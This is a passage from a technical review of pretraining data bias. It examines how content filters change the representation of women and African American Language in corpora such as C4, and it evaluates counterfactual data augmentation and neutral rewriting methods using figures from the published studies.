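| profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality, Wikipedia as standard | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
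| Quality, OpenWebText as standard | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The paper concludes that filters against harmful text worsen the shortage of women. The removal rates support this for four of the five filters, and Perspective removes so little that it hardly matters. However, the effect on the balance of the corpus is small. The C4 block list would lower women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. The OpenWebText filter would raise it to 24.7%, because that filter removes far more mentions of men. The paper gives the two quality filters less weight because they do not target harm, but deletions affect the balance of a corpus whatever their purpose.

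The test probably understates what the block list did to C4. It removed single sentences, whereas C4's builders threw out the whole document.

Quality filters are poor protection against harmful text. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% (93.5% in the paper's text) of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Both filters therefore raised the share of flagged text. If 10 in 1,000 sentences were flagged before the OpenWebText filter, nearly 13 in 1,000 would be flagged afterwards.

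"Harmful" is a loose label here. The five most frequent matches from the hate-speech list included "slave" and "married to", so many flagged sentences must come from histories and biographies that a good filter ought to keep. The classifiers also differed in what they flagged. FastText flagged 2,649 sentences and Perspective 459, and profanity-check matched 36% of FastText's choices. Developers who choose one of these tools also choose a definition of harm, and according to the paper, recent technical reports seldom give enough detail for an outsider to check that choice.

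### How much AAL the corpora contain

To find out whose language is in a text, an auditor has to recognise the language itself, because names and group words only show whom the text is about. AAL has regular grammatical features that mainstream English lacks. For example, "be" marks a habit in "he be walking to school", and "she fun" omits the verb "is".

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 mainly English pretraining corpora for AAL with the same dialect classifier that Dodge and colleagues had used. They scanned eight corpora in full and 250-gigabyte samples of the four largest.

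| Share of documents labelled AAL | Corpora |
|---|---|
| 0.18% | RedPajama-v2 (sample) |
| 0.12% | Dolma, RefinedWeb |
| 0.08% | The Pile |
| 0.07% | C4 |
| 0.03% | Dolmino, FineWeb (sample), OpenWebText |
| 0.02% | OLMo-mix (sample) |
| 0.01% | DCLM-Baseline (sample) |
| 0.007% | RedPajama |
| 0.0009% | FineWeb-Edu |

FineWeb-Edu, the baseline, contains only pages that a classifier rated as educational, and it has nine AAL documents per million. RedPajama-v2, whose builders filtered very little, has the most. For OLMo-mix and RedPajama-v2, the paper's counts of sampled documents don't match its percentages. The 317,178 AAL documents among the 238 million sampled from OLMo-mix would be 0.13%, and the count for RedPajama-v2 implies 0.39%.

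Deas and colleagues call AAL underrepresented compared with the US population. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) puts the number of speakers at over 30 million, or roughly 9% of Americans. Nine percent is too high a target for a web corpus, since people speak AAL more than they write it, most speakers also write mainstream English, and much English text comes from other countries. But even a target of 1% would be 14 times the share in C4.

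### When the dialect classifier is most confident

All these percentages depend on the classifier, so Deas and colleagues had people check it. Three annotators who speak AAL and have studied linguistics or language technology judged 1,054 texts from C4, including some that the block list had removed. They rated whether each text seemed human-written and whether it contained recognisable features of AAL. They agreed well on the second question, with a kappa of 0.75 after the team reduced the ratings to yes or no.

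| Classifier's probability that the text is AAL | Documents in C4 | Share in which annotators found AAL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

The classifier was right less often when it was more confident, the opposite of what a useful classifier should do. The lowest and highest bands each contained about a tenth of the judged texts, or roughly 105. If these behave like random samples, the drop of 21.7 percentage points between them has a 95% interval of about 9 to 34 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

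Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or artists' names, such as Lil Wayne, and one was an advertisement for a hip hop backing track. The classifier learned from tweets which words people in Black neighbourhoods use more than people elsewhere, and a page made up almost entirely of rappers' names contains few other words. Natural AAL consists mostly of words that all English speakers use, which probably lower its score.

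The grammatical features of AAL are also sparse in conversation. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, looked for five well-known features in 100 five-turn excerpts from interviews with AAL speakers and found none of them in 37 excerpts. A word-based classifier can therefore score a real conversation with an AAL speaker as less like AAL than an advertisement.

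In C4, raising the classifier probability required to accept a text as AAL from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 98% of the documents and makes the remaining sample less pure. The 0.5 threshold gives 60,204 documents, of which about 42% contain AAL if the annotators' rates hold. The 0.8 threshold leaves 1,042, of which 30% do. Many researchers use 0.8 because they expect a smaller but purer sample.

It also leaves the true amount of AAL in C4 unknown. The classifier labelled 280,604 documents as AAL because that was the most likely of its four categories, but in 79% of them the probability was below 0.5, a range for which the published check has no figures. If the 42% rate also applied to those documents, the true share would be about 0.03% instead of 0.07%. But the classifier must also miss AAL in documents it labels as something else, and nobody has counted those. AAL is certainly scarce in these corpora,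 but the percentages are hardly reliable to the second decimal place.

Better detectors now exist. De Timmerman and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025, to find the five features in their excerpts. It reached an average F1 of 0.84 with instructions people had edited, and 0.91 with instructions it wrote itself after feedback that it had raised too many false alarms. The second score is somewhat inflated because the feedback was based on the same excerpts. An older classifier, which Deas and colleagues used to count grammatical features, reached 0.73. The Gemini method needs 25 queries per excerpt, so an auditor would have to run it on samples or distil it into a cheaper model.

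### Present but misrepresented

Even text that contains AAL may poorly represent how its speakers talk. To find song lyrics, Deas and colleagues searched the AAL-labelled documents for strings that also occur in a large collection of hip hop lyrics. With eight-token strings, about 12% of the documents in C4 matched, and nearly 15% in the version without the block list. The researchers consider these figures underestimates because respelled or censored lyrics do not match. The figures could also be too high, because eight tokens are only six or seven words, and an everyday phrase of that length can appear independently in a song and a forum post.

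Hip hop is an important part of Black culture, but its language is a performance. A model trained on AAL mainly from lyrics would have little evidence of how an AAL speaker describes a symptom to a doctor or complains to a landlord. A corpus also has no label marking a text as a lyric unless the page included one.

The annotators also considered 51% of the C4 texts with AAL features unlikely to be by a native speaker, and 70% of these did not seem to be written by a human. Others came from companies that had borrowed the style for marketing, as in "Ball out by clicking the link below". The annotators may have been too suspicious, since people in an earlier study judged 21% of genuine AAL texts to be unnatural or not human. But even if a fifth of the annotators' doubts were misplaced, about 40% of the texts would still be imitations.

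Related varieties are also confused with AAL. The annotators found a passage in Hawaiian Creole among the supposed AAL texts, and one of the song lyrics the paper prints as an example is in Nigerian Pidgin.

A developer who measured only quantity could therefore try to fix the shortage of AAL by adding more lyrics and advertisements, and the model would learn a caricature. Deas and colleagues want AAL speakers to help choose the sources. They also warn that collecting more of a community's everyday language without its consent endangers people's privacy. A model trained on more AAL need not use more of it in its answers. The paper cites a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that write mainstream English, though they may still want to be understood when they write AAL themselves.

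### Do current filters prefer mainstream English?

Deas and colleagues tested 16 current filters for language, toxicity and quality on texts from RedPajama-v2. They compared scores for texts in African American Language (AAL) and White Mainstream English (WME), the variety associated with white Americans and common on Wikipedia. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave WME texts higher scores on average, so these filters are more likely to keep WME texts.

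A serious weakness of the test is that many of its AAL texts may not be AAL. The researchers selected texts that the dialect classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8. In C4, annotators found AAL in only about 30% of such texts, and the rest included keyword lists and advertisements. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, many of the rejected "AAL" texts were spam that a filter should reject. The AAL texts were also shorter, averaging 510 words or tokens against 785, and some quality classifiers respond to length. The 42% removal rate for the C4 block list relies on the same dialect classifier, so it may also count spam as AAL.

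Two of the three filters that did not favour WME were trained on Wikipedia, which fits this suspicion. The result is odd because a filter trained on Wikipedia should be especially likely to reject informal dialect. A simple classifier may score lists of proper names as encyclopedic, but nobody has tested this explanation.

A second experiment used texts of known origin, most of which did not depend on the dialect classifier: interviews with AAL speakers, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters favoured the interviews over the other two sources, which is encouraging because the interviews are the most natural AAL of the three. However, the experiment did not include interviews with WME speakers, so it cannot show whether the filters treat the two dialects equally when the type of text is the same. Web corpora also contain few interview transcripts. Deas and colleagues suspect that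 the choice of sources affects the representation of AAL more than the filters do, and the figures for C4 before and after its block list are consistent with this.

Other evidence also suggests that filters disadvantage non-standard language. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) cites earlier work in which quality filters disproportionately rated such varieties as low quality, and Wang and colleagues cite two studies in which removing toxic text also removed dialects and mentions of minorities. The direction of the bias is well supported, but its size for AAL in current filters remains unclear. Repeating the test with texts that AAL speakers had confirmed would help to settle this.

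### What the filters rightly removed

Leaving a corpus unfiltered does not make it fair. Raw web text is full of pornography, spam and abuse, some of it about the groups that filters disadvantage. The C4 block list removed many texts that the AAL-speaking annotators considered stereotyped or inappropriate for a model to produce, and both kinds were more common in the version of C4 without the list.

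The block list also left objectionable text in C4. The annotators judged 28.9% of the remaining AAL texts inappropriate and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes, though their agreement on stereotypes was no better than chance. Many of these texts contained listed words with asterisks or altered spelling. A block list doesn't catch spellings such as "f\*ck", even though it removes a doctor's text for containing the word "sex".

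Filtering out documents that mentioned lesbian and gay people also had both a benefit and a harm. If 22% of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" were harmless, the other 78% were sexual or offensive. Removing them all excluded articles about lesbians' marriages and health from the training data, but keeping them all would have added far more text that treats lesbians as a category of pornography.

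*What Are They Filtering Out?* reports that pornographic actor was the occupation filters removed most often among Western women, although it was not among these women's most common occupations in the unfiltered samples. The paper notes that such removals are not necessarily bad, even though they reduce the number of women in the corpus.

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using block lists to filter web corpora. That is sound advice for a rule that drops a whole document because of one word, but builders can still filter in other ways. They could use a classifier that considers context, check its removal rate for each group, and read a sample of what it removes from each. Publishing the removed text, as Dodge and colleagues did for C4, would let others repeat the check. These checks would not measure how filtering affects the model.

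### Why paired texts can mislead

To isolate the effect of dialect, an auditor might give a filter the same message twice, once in AAL and once in mainstream English. Any difference in the scores should then come from the dialect, provided the translation changes nothing else.

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) found in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* that one widely used set of pairs fails that condition. The set's creators took tweets that a classifier rated at least 99.9% likely to be AAL and paid crowdworkers to translate them into Standard American English, which the instructions described as the language of formal and professional settings. Workers had to correct punctuation, spell out acronyms and delete emoticons, so the translations differ from the originals in formality as well as dialect.

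The workers then made changes that nobody had asked for. They expanded contractions, which made the translations stiffer and longer. They had instructions to keep swear words, apart from one racial slur, but in over 10% of pairs the original contains more swearing than the translation. One original tweet is about people saying "that's funny" when a joke has failed. It contains the abbreviation "ppl" but no AAL grammar, and the translation mainly changes "that's" to "that is", so the two versions differ mainly in formality.

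Differences in swearing and style between AAL tweets and their translations can distort an audit of filters, because toxicity filters react to swearing and quality filters to style. Suppose a toxicity filter rejects 120 of 1,000 AAL tweets and only 40 of their translations. If 70 of the 80 extra rejections come from pairs in which the translator deleted a swear word, only 10 are left for dialect, punctuation and everything else to explain, so the full gap would overstate dialect bias. An auditor can easily check for this by repeating the comparison on pairs with equal amounts of swearing.

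Better translators would not entirely solve the problem. Standard American English is partly defined by its formality, as Harvey and colleagues acknowledge, so a perfectly matched pair may not exist. They suggest comparing AAL tweets with ordinary tweets by other people, which are about equally casual. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) does this with 200 tweets from each group, all written by real speakers. However, the two groups may tweet about different things, and a filter might be reacting to the topic.

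Another option is to generate the AAL version by rule. Harvey and colleagues recommend Multi-VALUE, a program that inserts grammatical features linguists have documented for each dialect. They warn against using language models, which exaggerate those features. Multi-VALUE leaves swearing and most of the wording unchanged, but its output can be easier for models to handle than real AAL. De Timmerman and colleagues cite an experiment in which models' scores on reasoning tests fell considerably less when features were inserted by rule than when people rewrote the questions in AAL. An audit that uses rule-generated text could therefore miss part of the bias that real speakers face.

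*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* still uses translated pairs, but only those that annotators find natural and that give stable predictions. This reduces noise but limits the test to the cleanest examples. Since each method has a different flaw, an auditor can learn more by running two of them, such as rule-based pairs and unpaired tweets. If a filter scores AAL lower in both, a translator's habits or a difference in topic can't alone explain the result.

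## Swapping one group for another

Filters can only remove text. To make an underrepresented group appear more often without finding new sources, a developer can edit the existing text, most simply by changing "he" to "she". This method is called counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). A program copies sentences, swaps words for one group with words for another, and either adds the copies to the corpus or replaces the originals with them.

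In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) took a list of gendered pairs such as "actor" and "actress", replaced every listed word in a text with its partner, and added the result to the original text. Even this simple swap requires some grammar, because "her" becomes "him" in "I saw her" but "his" in "her book". They then used the doubled text to train a model that works out which person a pronoun refers to. The average gap between the model's scores for "he" and "she" with the same occupation shrank by 66%, and its F1 rose from 67.2 to 67.4.

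### One-sided and two-sided swaps

A one-sided swap replaces the original sentence with the altered one, while a two-sided swap keeps both. Suppose a corpus has six sentences about engineers that use "he" and four about nurses that use "she". Swapping every pronoun one-sidedly leaves six engineers with "she" and four nurses with "he", so the imbalance is reversed. A two-sided swap doubles the corpus to twenty sentences, and each occupation appears equally often with "he" and "she".

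| Corpus | Sentences | He / she | Engineers, he / she | Nurses, he / she |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6 / 4 | 6 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
| One-sided, one male sentence changed | 10 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 1 | 0 / 4 |
| One-sided, half the male sentences changed | 10 | 3 / 7 | 3 / 3 | 0 / 4 |
| Two-sided | 20 | 10 / 10 | 6 / 6 | 4 / 4 |

Changing one sentence equalises the pronouns and brings the Demographic Representation score (DR), the distance from equal shares, to 0. But five of the six engineers are still men and every nurse is still a woman. Changing half of the male sentences balances the engineers but leaves women with seven sentences out of ten. A one-sided swap from male to female can't produce a male nurse. The two-sided swap balances both occupations because it pairs every sentence with a gender-swapped version.

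Adding a swapped copy of every document doubles the length of the corpus and makes its word counts unnatural. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, point out that almost every word in a doubled corpus occurs an even number of times, which never happens in natural text. They prefer to flip a coin for each document and replace it with its swapped version half the time, swapping in both directions. If each of the ten sentences were a separate document, this would give three engineers and two nurses of each gender on average, with no extra text. For an occupation that appears in only a few documents, though, chance can easily leave the genders unbalanced.

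Named people complicate every version. Lu and colleagues left gendered words alone when they referred to a named person, so that Queen Elizabeth would not become a king. Hall Maudslay and colleagues object that this can strengthen a bias. If a text describes Tom as a powerful executive and calls him "he", the swapped copy keeps "he", and the corpus now pairs "he" with "powerful executive" twice. If the engineers in the ten-sentence example were all named men and the nurses all unnamed women, a two-sided swap would copy the engineers unchanged and turn the copied nurses into men, giving 16 male sentences and 4 female ones.

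Their remedy is to swap first names as well. They paired the 2,500 most common names of each gender in US records, matching each name with one about as common and as typical of its gender. If the program paired James with the much rarer Sybil, "Sybil" would appear mostly in passages originally written about men, so it would become a new marker for them. Swapping well-matched names keeps names and pronouns in agreement, but it makes the text less accurate. For example, an article about James Watt would credit his steam engine to a nonexistent woman called Watt.

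### Plain swaps and checked swaps

Görge and colleagues compared a plain one-sided swap with a more careful one on Small Heap. The plain version changes each eligible sentence with a probability of 50% and uses a replacement from the other group's word list. The careful version adds four steps:

1. It skips sentences that contain a year or a word such as "president", "war" or "died", because a swap there is likely to falsify history or politics.
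2. It estimates how many sentences must change to bring DR close to 0, instead of relying on a coin.
3. A language model picks the replacement word in 80% of cases. The rest are random, for variety.
4. A language model compares the old and new sentences and rejects the new one if it is ungrammatical or factually wrong.

| Attribute | Version | Sentences changed | DR before | DR after | Decisions judged correct |
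|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Plain | 189,667 | 0.216 | 0.121 | 40% |
| Gender | Careful | 80,279 | 0.216 | 0.080 | 77% |
| Age | Plain | 18,056 | 0.355 | 0.054 | 23% |
| Age | Careful | 1,306 | 0.355 | 0.334 | 78% |
| Religion | Plain | 6,124 | 0.409 | 0.217 | 6% |
| Religion | Careful | 1,216 | 0.409 | 0.378 | 46% |

For gender, the careful version does better on both DR and correctness. For age and religion, the developer has to choose between a lower DR and more correct decisions. For religion, plain swapping nearly halves DR but gets 94% of decisions wrong, while the careful version is still wrong more than half the time and barely changes DR. The paper's text gives the careful version's correctness as more than 70%, which is not true for religion.

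One person judged 100 sentences for grammar, factual accuracy and fit with the context, so even a fluent swap could count as wrong. With a sample this small, chance could shift a percentage by about ten points either way. The differences between the two versions are real, but nobody knows whether a second judge would have agreed. "Correct" also includes decisions to leave a sentence unchanged. The careful version changed only 2% of the sentences about age, so its 78% may be a poor measure of the quality of the sentences it did change.

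The DR for plain gender swapping also doesn't show that the majority changed from 72% male to about 62% female. Before swapping, men had 592,243 of the 827,704 mentions in Small Heap. Each of the 189,667 changed sentences lost at least one male mention, so men must have ended up with less than 49%. A DR of 0.121 then means that women had about 62%. The coin makes this reversal almost inevitable, because changing half of a majority's mentions always leaves it with less than half of the total, unless it had all the mentions to begin with. The careful version probably left men with a majority of about 58%.

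### Why pronouns are easy and religion is hard

An English writer who refers back to a single person usually has to choose between "he" and "she", even if the person's gender is irrelevant to the subject. "The engineer said she would review the code" therefore works equally well with "he". Writers don't have to mention an engineer's age or religion, and they seldom do unless it matters. Görge and colleagues explain that a word like "Lutheran" is usually there for a reason, and that the rest of the sentence depends on it.

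Swapping is also harder when a word has no clear counterpart in the other group. "Brother" can become "sister", but "Lutheran" has no counterpart in Hinduism. In one example from Görge and colleagues, the plain version changed a Lutheran credit union to a "satsangi" one, using a word for a member of a Hindu devotional community, while the careful version made it Jewish. Age words were no easier to swap. When an athlete missed the fans, "especially the kids", the plain version replaced "the kids" with "the over-70s" and the careful version used "the elderly".

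### What goes wrong in a swap

The errors fall into four classes, and a check that catches one may do nothing about another.

Swapping gendered words can falsify history. Small Heap contains a news sentence about a billionaire technology investor who says he has enough support for a ballot on splitting California into six states. Both versions of the swap changed "he" to "she", although the investor was a real man, Tim Draper. The careful version's keyword list catches many such sentences, but it also leaves politics and history as male as they were, so the added women appear mainly in other kinds of text.

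Görge and colleagues' program works on one sentence at a time, so it can make a person's gender inconsistent across a document. If an article has five sentences about the same man and the plain version flips a coin to decide whether to change each one, the chance that it changes all or none of them is only 1 in 16. Otherwise, the man is "he" in some sentences and "she" in others. The language model that checks the result cannot detect this because it receives only the old and new versions of a single sentence. Hall Maudslay and colleagues avoid the problem by flipping one coin for the whole document.

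**Facts true of one group only.** *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example of a man having hot flashes because of menopause. A language model can easily reject that sentence, and the instructions for Görge and colleagues' checker list a pregnant man as an invalid case. Swapped social facts are harder to catch because a sentence like "Women earn less than men for the same work" is just as grammatical with the groups reversed. A two-sided corpus would contain both versions equally often, so a model trained on it could not learn from it which group the pay gap harms.

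**Invented associations.** A report in Small Heap says that a Catholic school fired a teacher who had named her female partner in her mother's obituary. The careful version changed the school to a Hindu one. The new sentence blames Hindus for something they did not do, but it is fluent and believable, so neither a grammar check nor general knowledge would reveal the error. Even the instructions for choosing words contain the same kind of error. They recommend "The Jewish monk meditated daily" as a natural replacement for a sentence about a Buddhist monk, although Judaism has essentially no monastic tradition.

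Invented associations do the most damage to the smallest groups. Small Heap had only 377 real mentions of Buddhism. If the plain version spread its swaps evenly over the four minority religions, the new corpus would look more balanced, but at least four in five of its mentions of Buddhism would come from sentences originally about Christians. An even spread would give a DR very close to the reported one.

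### Letting a language model rewrite the passage

Swapping single words is not enough for longer texts. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) notes that removing every reference to a group often takes several consistent edits, including some to indirect references. To turn a report of a Muslim wedding into one of a Christian wedding, for instance, a program has to change the mosque and the imam as well as the word "Muslim". A language model can do this because it rewrites the whole passage.

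Karri and Mallireddy (2025), in *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, had a model write gender-swapped paraphrases of short sentences about people in various professions. They then screened the paraphrases for changed meaning, the wrong gender and toxic wording, and checked some by hand. A classifier trained without swaps was 96.7% accurate, with a gap of 7.2 percentage points between genders. Plain swapping cut the gap to 0.7 points but lowered accuracy to 95.6%, while the paraphrases cut it to 1.9 points and raised accuracy to 99.1%. Plain swapping therefore narrowed the gap more, at least on short sentences with a pronoun and a profession, which are the easiest kind to swap.

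In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) swapped gendered words in news commentary, then asked Llama-3-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, to rephrase each sentence with more context. They discarded the 30% of results whose meaning was most uncertain to the model being trained. One of their tests measures how often a model scores a meaningful continuation above a meaningless one. BERT did so 79.9% of the time before fine-tuning, 68.4% after fine-tuning on plain swaps, and 78.7% after fine-tuning on swaps with added context. The comparison includes no model fine-tuned on the unswapped text, so some of the drop may come from fine-tuning itself.

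These results suggest that awkward swaps can harm a model's command of language and that richer sentences largely prevent this. They don't measure whether the sentences are true. The added context is invented, and a filter for uncertain meaning would keep a sentence that is clear but false. Models can also add associations of their own. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), a model rewrote a text about sport to be about travel, and the Arabic version mentioned Dubai although nothing in the original suggested it.

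### Languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish, changing the gender of one word forces changes in others. "El ingeniero experto" (the expert engineer) has to become "la ingeniera experta", with a new article, noun and adjective. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (2019) showed that plain swapping produces ungrammatical sentences in such languages. Its method analyses the sentence and then re-inflects every word that has to agree.

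Each step can fail. *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (2023) applied this approach to French and Italian and found that it rarely marked articles and similar words for change. A separate program for producing the new forms often got those words wrong and often left the name of the profession unchanged. If a sentence mentions two people, the program must also work out which adjectives describe which person. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) treated a reliable method for this as beyond its scope and used a rough one.

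Newer models still miss gendered words. In *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025), a model asked to find the gendered wording in Italian sentences found all of it in 45% of sentences and none of it in 20%. A swap must change every gendered word, because a single missed ending leaves a sentence that mixes masculine and feminine forms.

The same agreement rules can spoil a test of a trained model. If a Spanish prompt begins "Ella es" (she is), the model will choose "ingeniera" over "ingeniero" because the grammar requires it, whatever the model associates with women. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) therefore leaves both the pronoun and the occupation blank and offers them as a pair, either "él" with "ingeniero" or "ella" with "ingeniera". Both options are then grammatical, so the model's choice shows something about its associations.

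### Is a false but balanced sentence acceptable?

One argument for allowing false sentences in a corpus is that true sentences can mislead when taken together. If every engineer in a corpus is a man, each sentence may be accurate, but a model can still learn that engineers are men. Changing half of the engineers to women corrects this false generalisation and falsifies only details that nobody needs. Corpora also contain many novels, whose characters never existed, and few people think this makes the novels unfit for training.

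An experiment in *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) supports this view. The researchers took two versions of OLMo 2, an open language model, and repeated a short, early stretch of their pretraining on altered text. In documents that mentioned a profession for which the model showed bias, they changed every pronoun of the stereotypical gender to the other gender, without checking whether it referred to the person in that profession. They then tested how well the models identified which of two people in a sentence "he" or "she" referred to. Before the change, both models did better when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. Afterwards this advantage shrank in both, for male and female stereotypes.

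The case against swapping rests on how models learn facts, and the evidence comes from the same paper. When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", the models became less likely to learn it. When they moved such documents earlier in training, the models learned more of the facts early. A model that learns true facts from words that occur together has no obvious way to avoid learning false ones from swapped documents, since a swapped news report, unlike a novel, looks exactly like a true one. The experiment with pronouns measured only gender bias, so it cannot show what else the models learned from documents in which a named man had become "she".

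Changing the Catholic school to a Hindu one because the corpus has too few Hindus also attributes to Hindus a decision they did not make. One-sided swapping rewrites text about the majority as text about minorities, including accounts of the majority's scandals and crimes. A member of a minority could reasonably prefer being absent from the corpus to being described this way.

Which side is right depends on what the sentence claims. If a sentence says that an unnamed engineer will review the code, changing her to a man tells the reader nothing false about the world. The case for swapping is convincing for such sentences, provided that the program changes the whole document consistently. It fails for named people, for facts about how groups are treated, and for nearly everything about religion, where changing the word changes the claim. A developer who wants a corpus to include more about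 Buddhists has to find texts about them instead of swapping words in other texts.

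## Rewriting biased text in neutral words

In neutral rewriting, a program rephrases a passage to remove slanted or group-marked wording while trying to keep the meaning. For example, "The chairman resigned" becomes "The chairperson resigned". This keeps the text in the corpus, which filtering does not, and avoids giving people a false identity, which can happen when a program swaps one group for another.

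Rewriting biased text in neutral words works only when the bias is in the wording. "Old people cannot learn to code" contains no loaded words, but the claim itself is a stereotype. A rewrite that preserves the meaning will also preserve the stereotype, while "Some people find coding hard" makes a different claim. Better rewriters won't solve this, so developers have to decide separately what to do with such sentences.

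### Learning from Wikipedia's editors

A rewriter that learns from examples needs each sentence in two versions, before and after someone neutralised it. Wikipedia is a good source because it requires a neutral point of view, and editors often cite that rule when they change a sentence. Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019) collected 423,823 such revisions, made between 2004 and 2019, for *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*. They dropped revisions that changed several sentences, replaced more than half of the words or only fixed grammar, which left 181,496 pairs. In one pair, an editor changed "Arab militants" to "Arab forces" in a sentence that already called the other side "Jewish forces".

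One of the team's two programs works in two stages. A detector estimates the probability p that each word is biased. An editing model, which represents each word as a list of numbers h, then adds a second list v in proportion to that probability:

h′ = h + p × v

If p is close to 0, the word's numbers barely change and the editing model usually copies the word. If p is close to 1, the added numbers signal the model to replace or delete the word. The program learns v from the pairs, and a user can set p by hand to target a particular word.

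The team trained and tested it on pairs in which the editor had changed a single word. It reproduced the editor's sentence exactly in 45.8% of test cases. This score understates its ability because a sentence can have several neutral versions. Of 50 sampled errors by the two programs, 21 were edits that differed from the editor's, and about 17 of those were still valid.

A bigger limitation for work on group bias is that few of the pairs involve assumptions about a group. In a hand-labelled sample of 500, only 12% did, such as a sentence saying that a typical programmer "spends his career" in obscurity. Another 58% concerned subjective framing such as praise, and 25% concerned how believable a claim sounds. The pairs therefore give a rewriting model many more examples of removing words like "magnificent" than of correcting assumptions about gender, race or religion.

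Current systems still use these pairs. *AutoJourn* (2026), a tool for machine-written news, rewrites sentences with models trained on them and can fall back on a larger language model. The smaller models cut the estimated probability of bias by 82% to 85%, for example from 0.90 to about 0.15. However, the estimate comes from the system's own bias detector, so a rewriter can score well by avoiding the words that the detector reacts to, even if readers would not find the result fairer.

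### Hiding the group from a classifier

Another approach needs no pairs. He, Majumder and McAuley (2021), in *Detect and Perturb*, worked with reference letters for applicants to a graduate programme in computer science. They first trained a classifier to predict an applicant's gender from the sentences in a letter. Their program masks the words that the classifier relies on most, which may include "lovely" and "popular" as well as "her" and "girl". A second model then fills the gaps. As it writes, the program keeps adjusting the model's internal state to reduce this quantity:

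L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(a)

Here n is the number of groups and p(a) is the probability that the classifier assigns to group a. With two groups and natural logarithms, L is 1.20 if the classifier assigns 90% to one gender, and 0.69, its lowest possible value, if it assigns 50% to each. The program therefore steers towards sentences for which the classifier assigns each gender a similar probability.

The classifier identified the applicant's gender 92.5% of the time from the original letters and 51.6% from the rewritten ones. When the team only replaced words by rule, for example "she" with "they", the classifier was still right 74.0% of the time. Much of the information about gender was therefore in the description of the applicant, which pronoun replacement does not change.

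The rewriting also changed what the letters said. One referee wrote that "her course" had made "this lovely girl really popular in classroom". In the program's version, "this course" made "this young student really shine". The new sentence no longer gives her credit for the course, and it replaces "popular" with "shine", which has a different meaning.

He and colleagues tested whether useful content survived by having another classifier predict whether the university had admitted the applicant. The classifier was 63.2% accurate on the original letters and 63.0% accurate on the rewritten ones. A version of the program that skipped the masking step produced near-gibberish, including a sentence that began "A class almost one third time", yet the classifier still scored 58.7% on its output. Because accuracy was only about four points lower on near-gibberish than on the careful rewrites, this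 test can't show whether a letter has lost a qualification. The researchers warn that neutralising can remove meaningful information, and they want a person to check the output.

### Making the training pairs in reverse

For gendered wording, developers can use rules to create pairs of biased and gender-fair sentences. The older method uses rules to make ordinary text gender-fair and trains a model to imitate the result, including any mistakes the rules make. In *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text*, Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues (2023) instead collected sentences that people had already written in gender-fair language and used rules to make them biased, for example by turning "they know" into "she knows". The mistakes are then in the input, and the model learns to produce sentences that people wrote.

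In English, the two methods work about equally well. Between 9% and 14% of the words in the gendered test sentences differed from a neutral reference before rewriting, and less than 0.5% afterwards. German is harder because a word like "Leiter" can mean a leader or a ladder, and only the first meaning needs a gender-neutral form. To avoid writing rules for such cases, Amrhein and colleagues used translation software's known bias towards masculine forms. When they translated gender-fair German into English and back, the software returned a masculine form in about 90% of cases, which gave them millions of fair sentences paired with biased versions. The resulting model cut the share of wrong words from 20.6% to 13.2%, compared with 15.0% for a rule-based program.

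The team then asked 294 volunteers, recruited through groups that oppose gender discrimination, to rate how gender-fair German paragraphs were from 1 to 5. The originals averaged 1.79, the model's versions 2.93 and human rewrites 3.98. About two thirds of the volunteers disagreed that an error-free text without gender-fair wording was preferable to a gender-fair one with errors. That is reasonable for readers, who can overlook a wrong word ending, but a language model trained on the text would learn the wrong endings too.

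The German and English rewriters also have opposite effects on who is visible in the text. Gender-fair German explicitly marks all genders, so rewriting "Lehrer" (teachers) adds a mention of women, whereas replacing the English "she" with "they" removes the reference to a woman because "they" doesn't mark gender.

### Detecting, explaining and rewriting

Newer systems combine these steps. In *UnBias-Plus*, Radwan, ElKady and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small Qwen models to find biased phrases, classify each one, rate its severity, explain the problem, suggest a replacement, and then rewrite the whole text. They tested the models on 175 biased and 175 unbiased samples from BABE, a collection of news text that experts labeled for bias. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged much of the output.

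| Measure | 8-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias removed | 60.6% | 57.5% |
| Biased words found | 71% | 85% |
| Recognising unbiased text, out of 5 (mean / median) | 4.16 / 5 | 3.44 / 2 |
| Avoiding needless edits, out of 5 (mean / median) | 4.44 / 5 | 3.97 / 3 |
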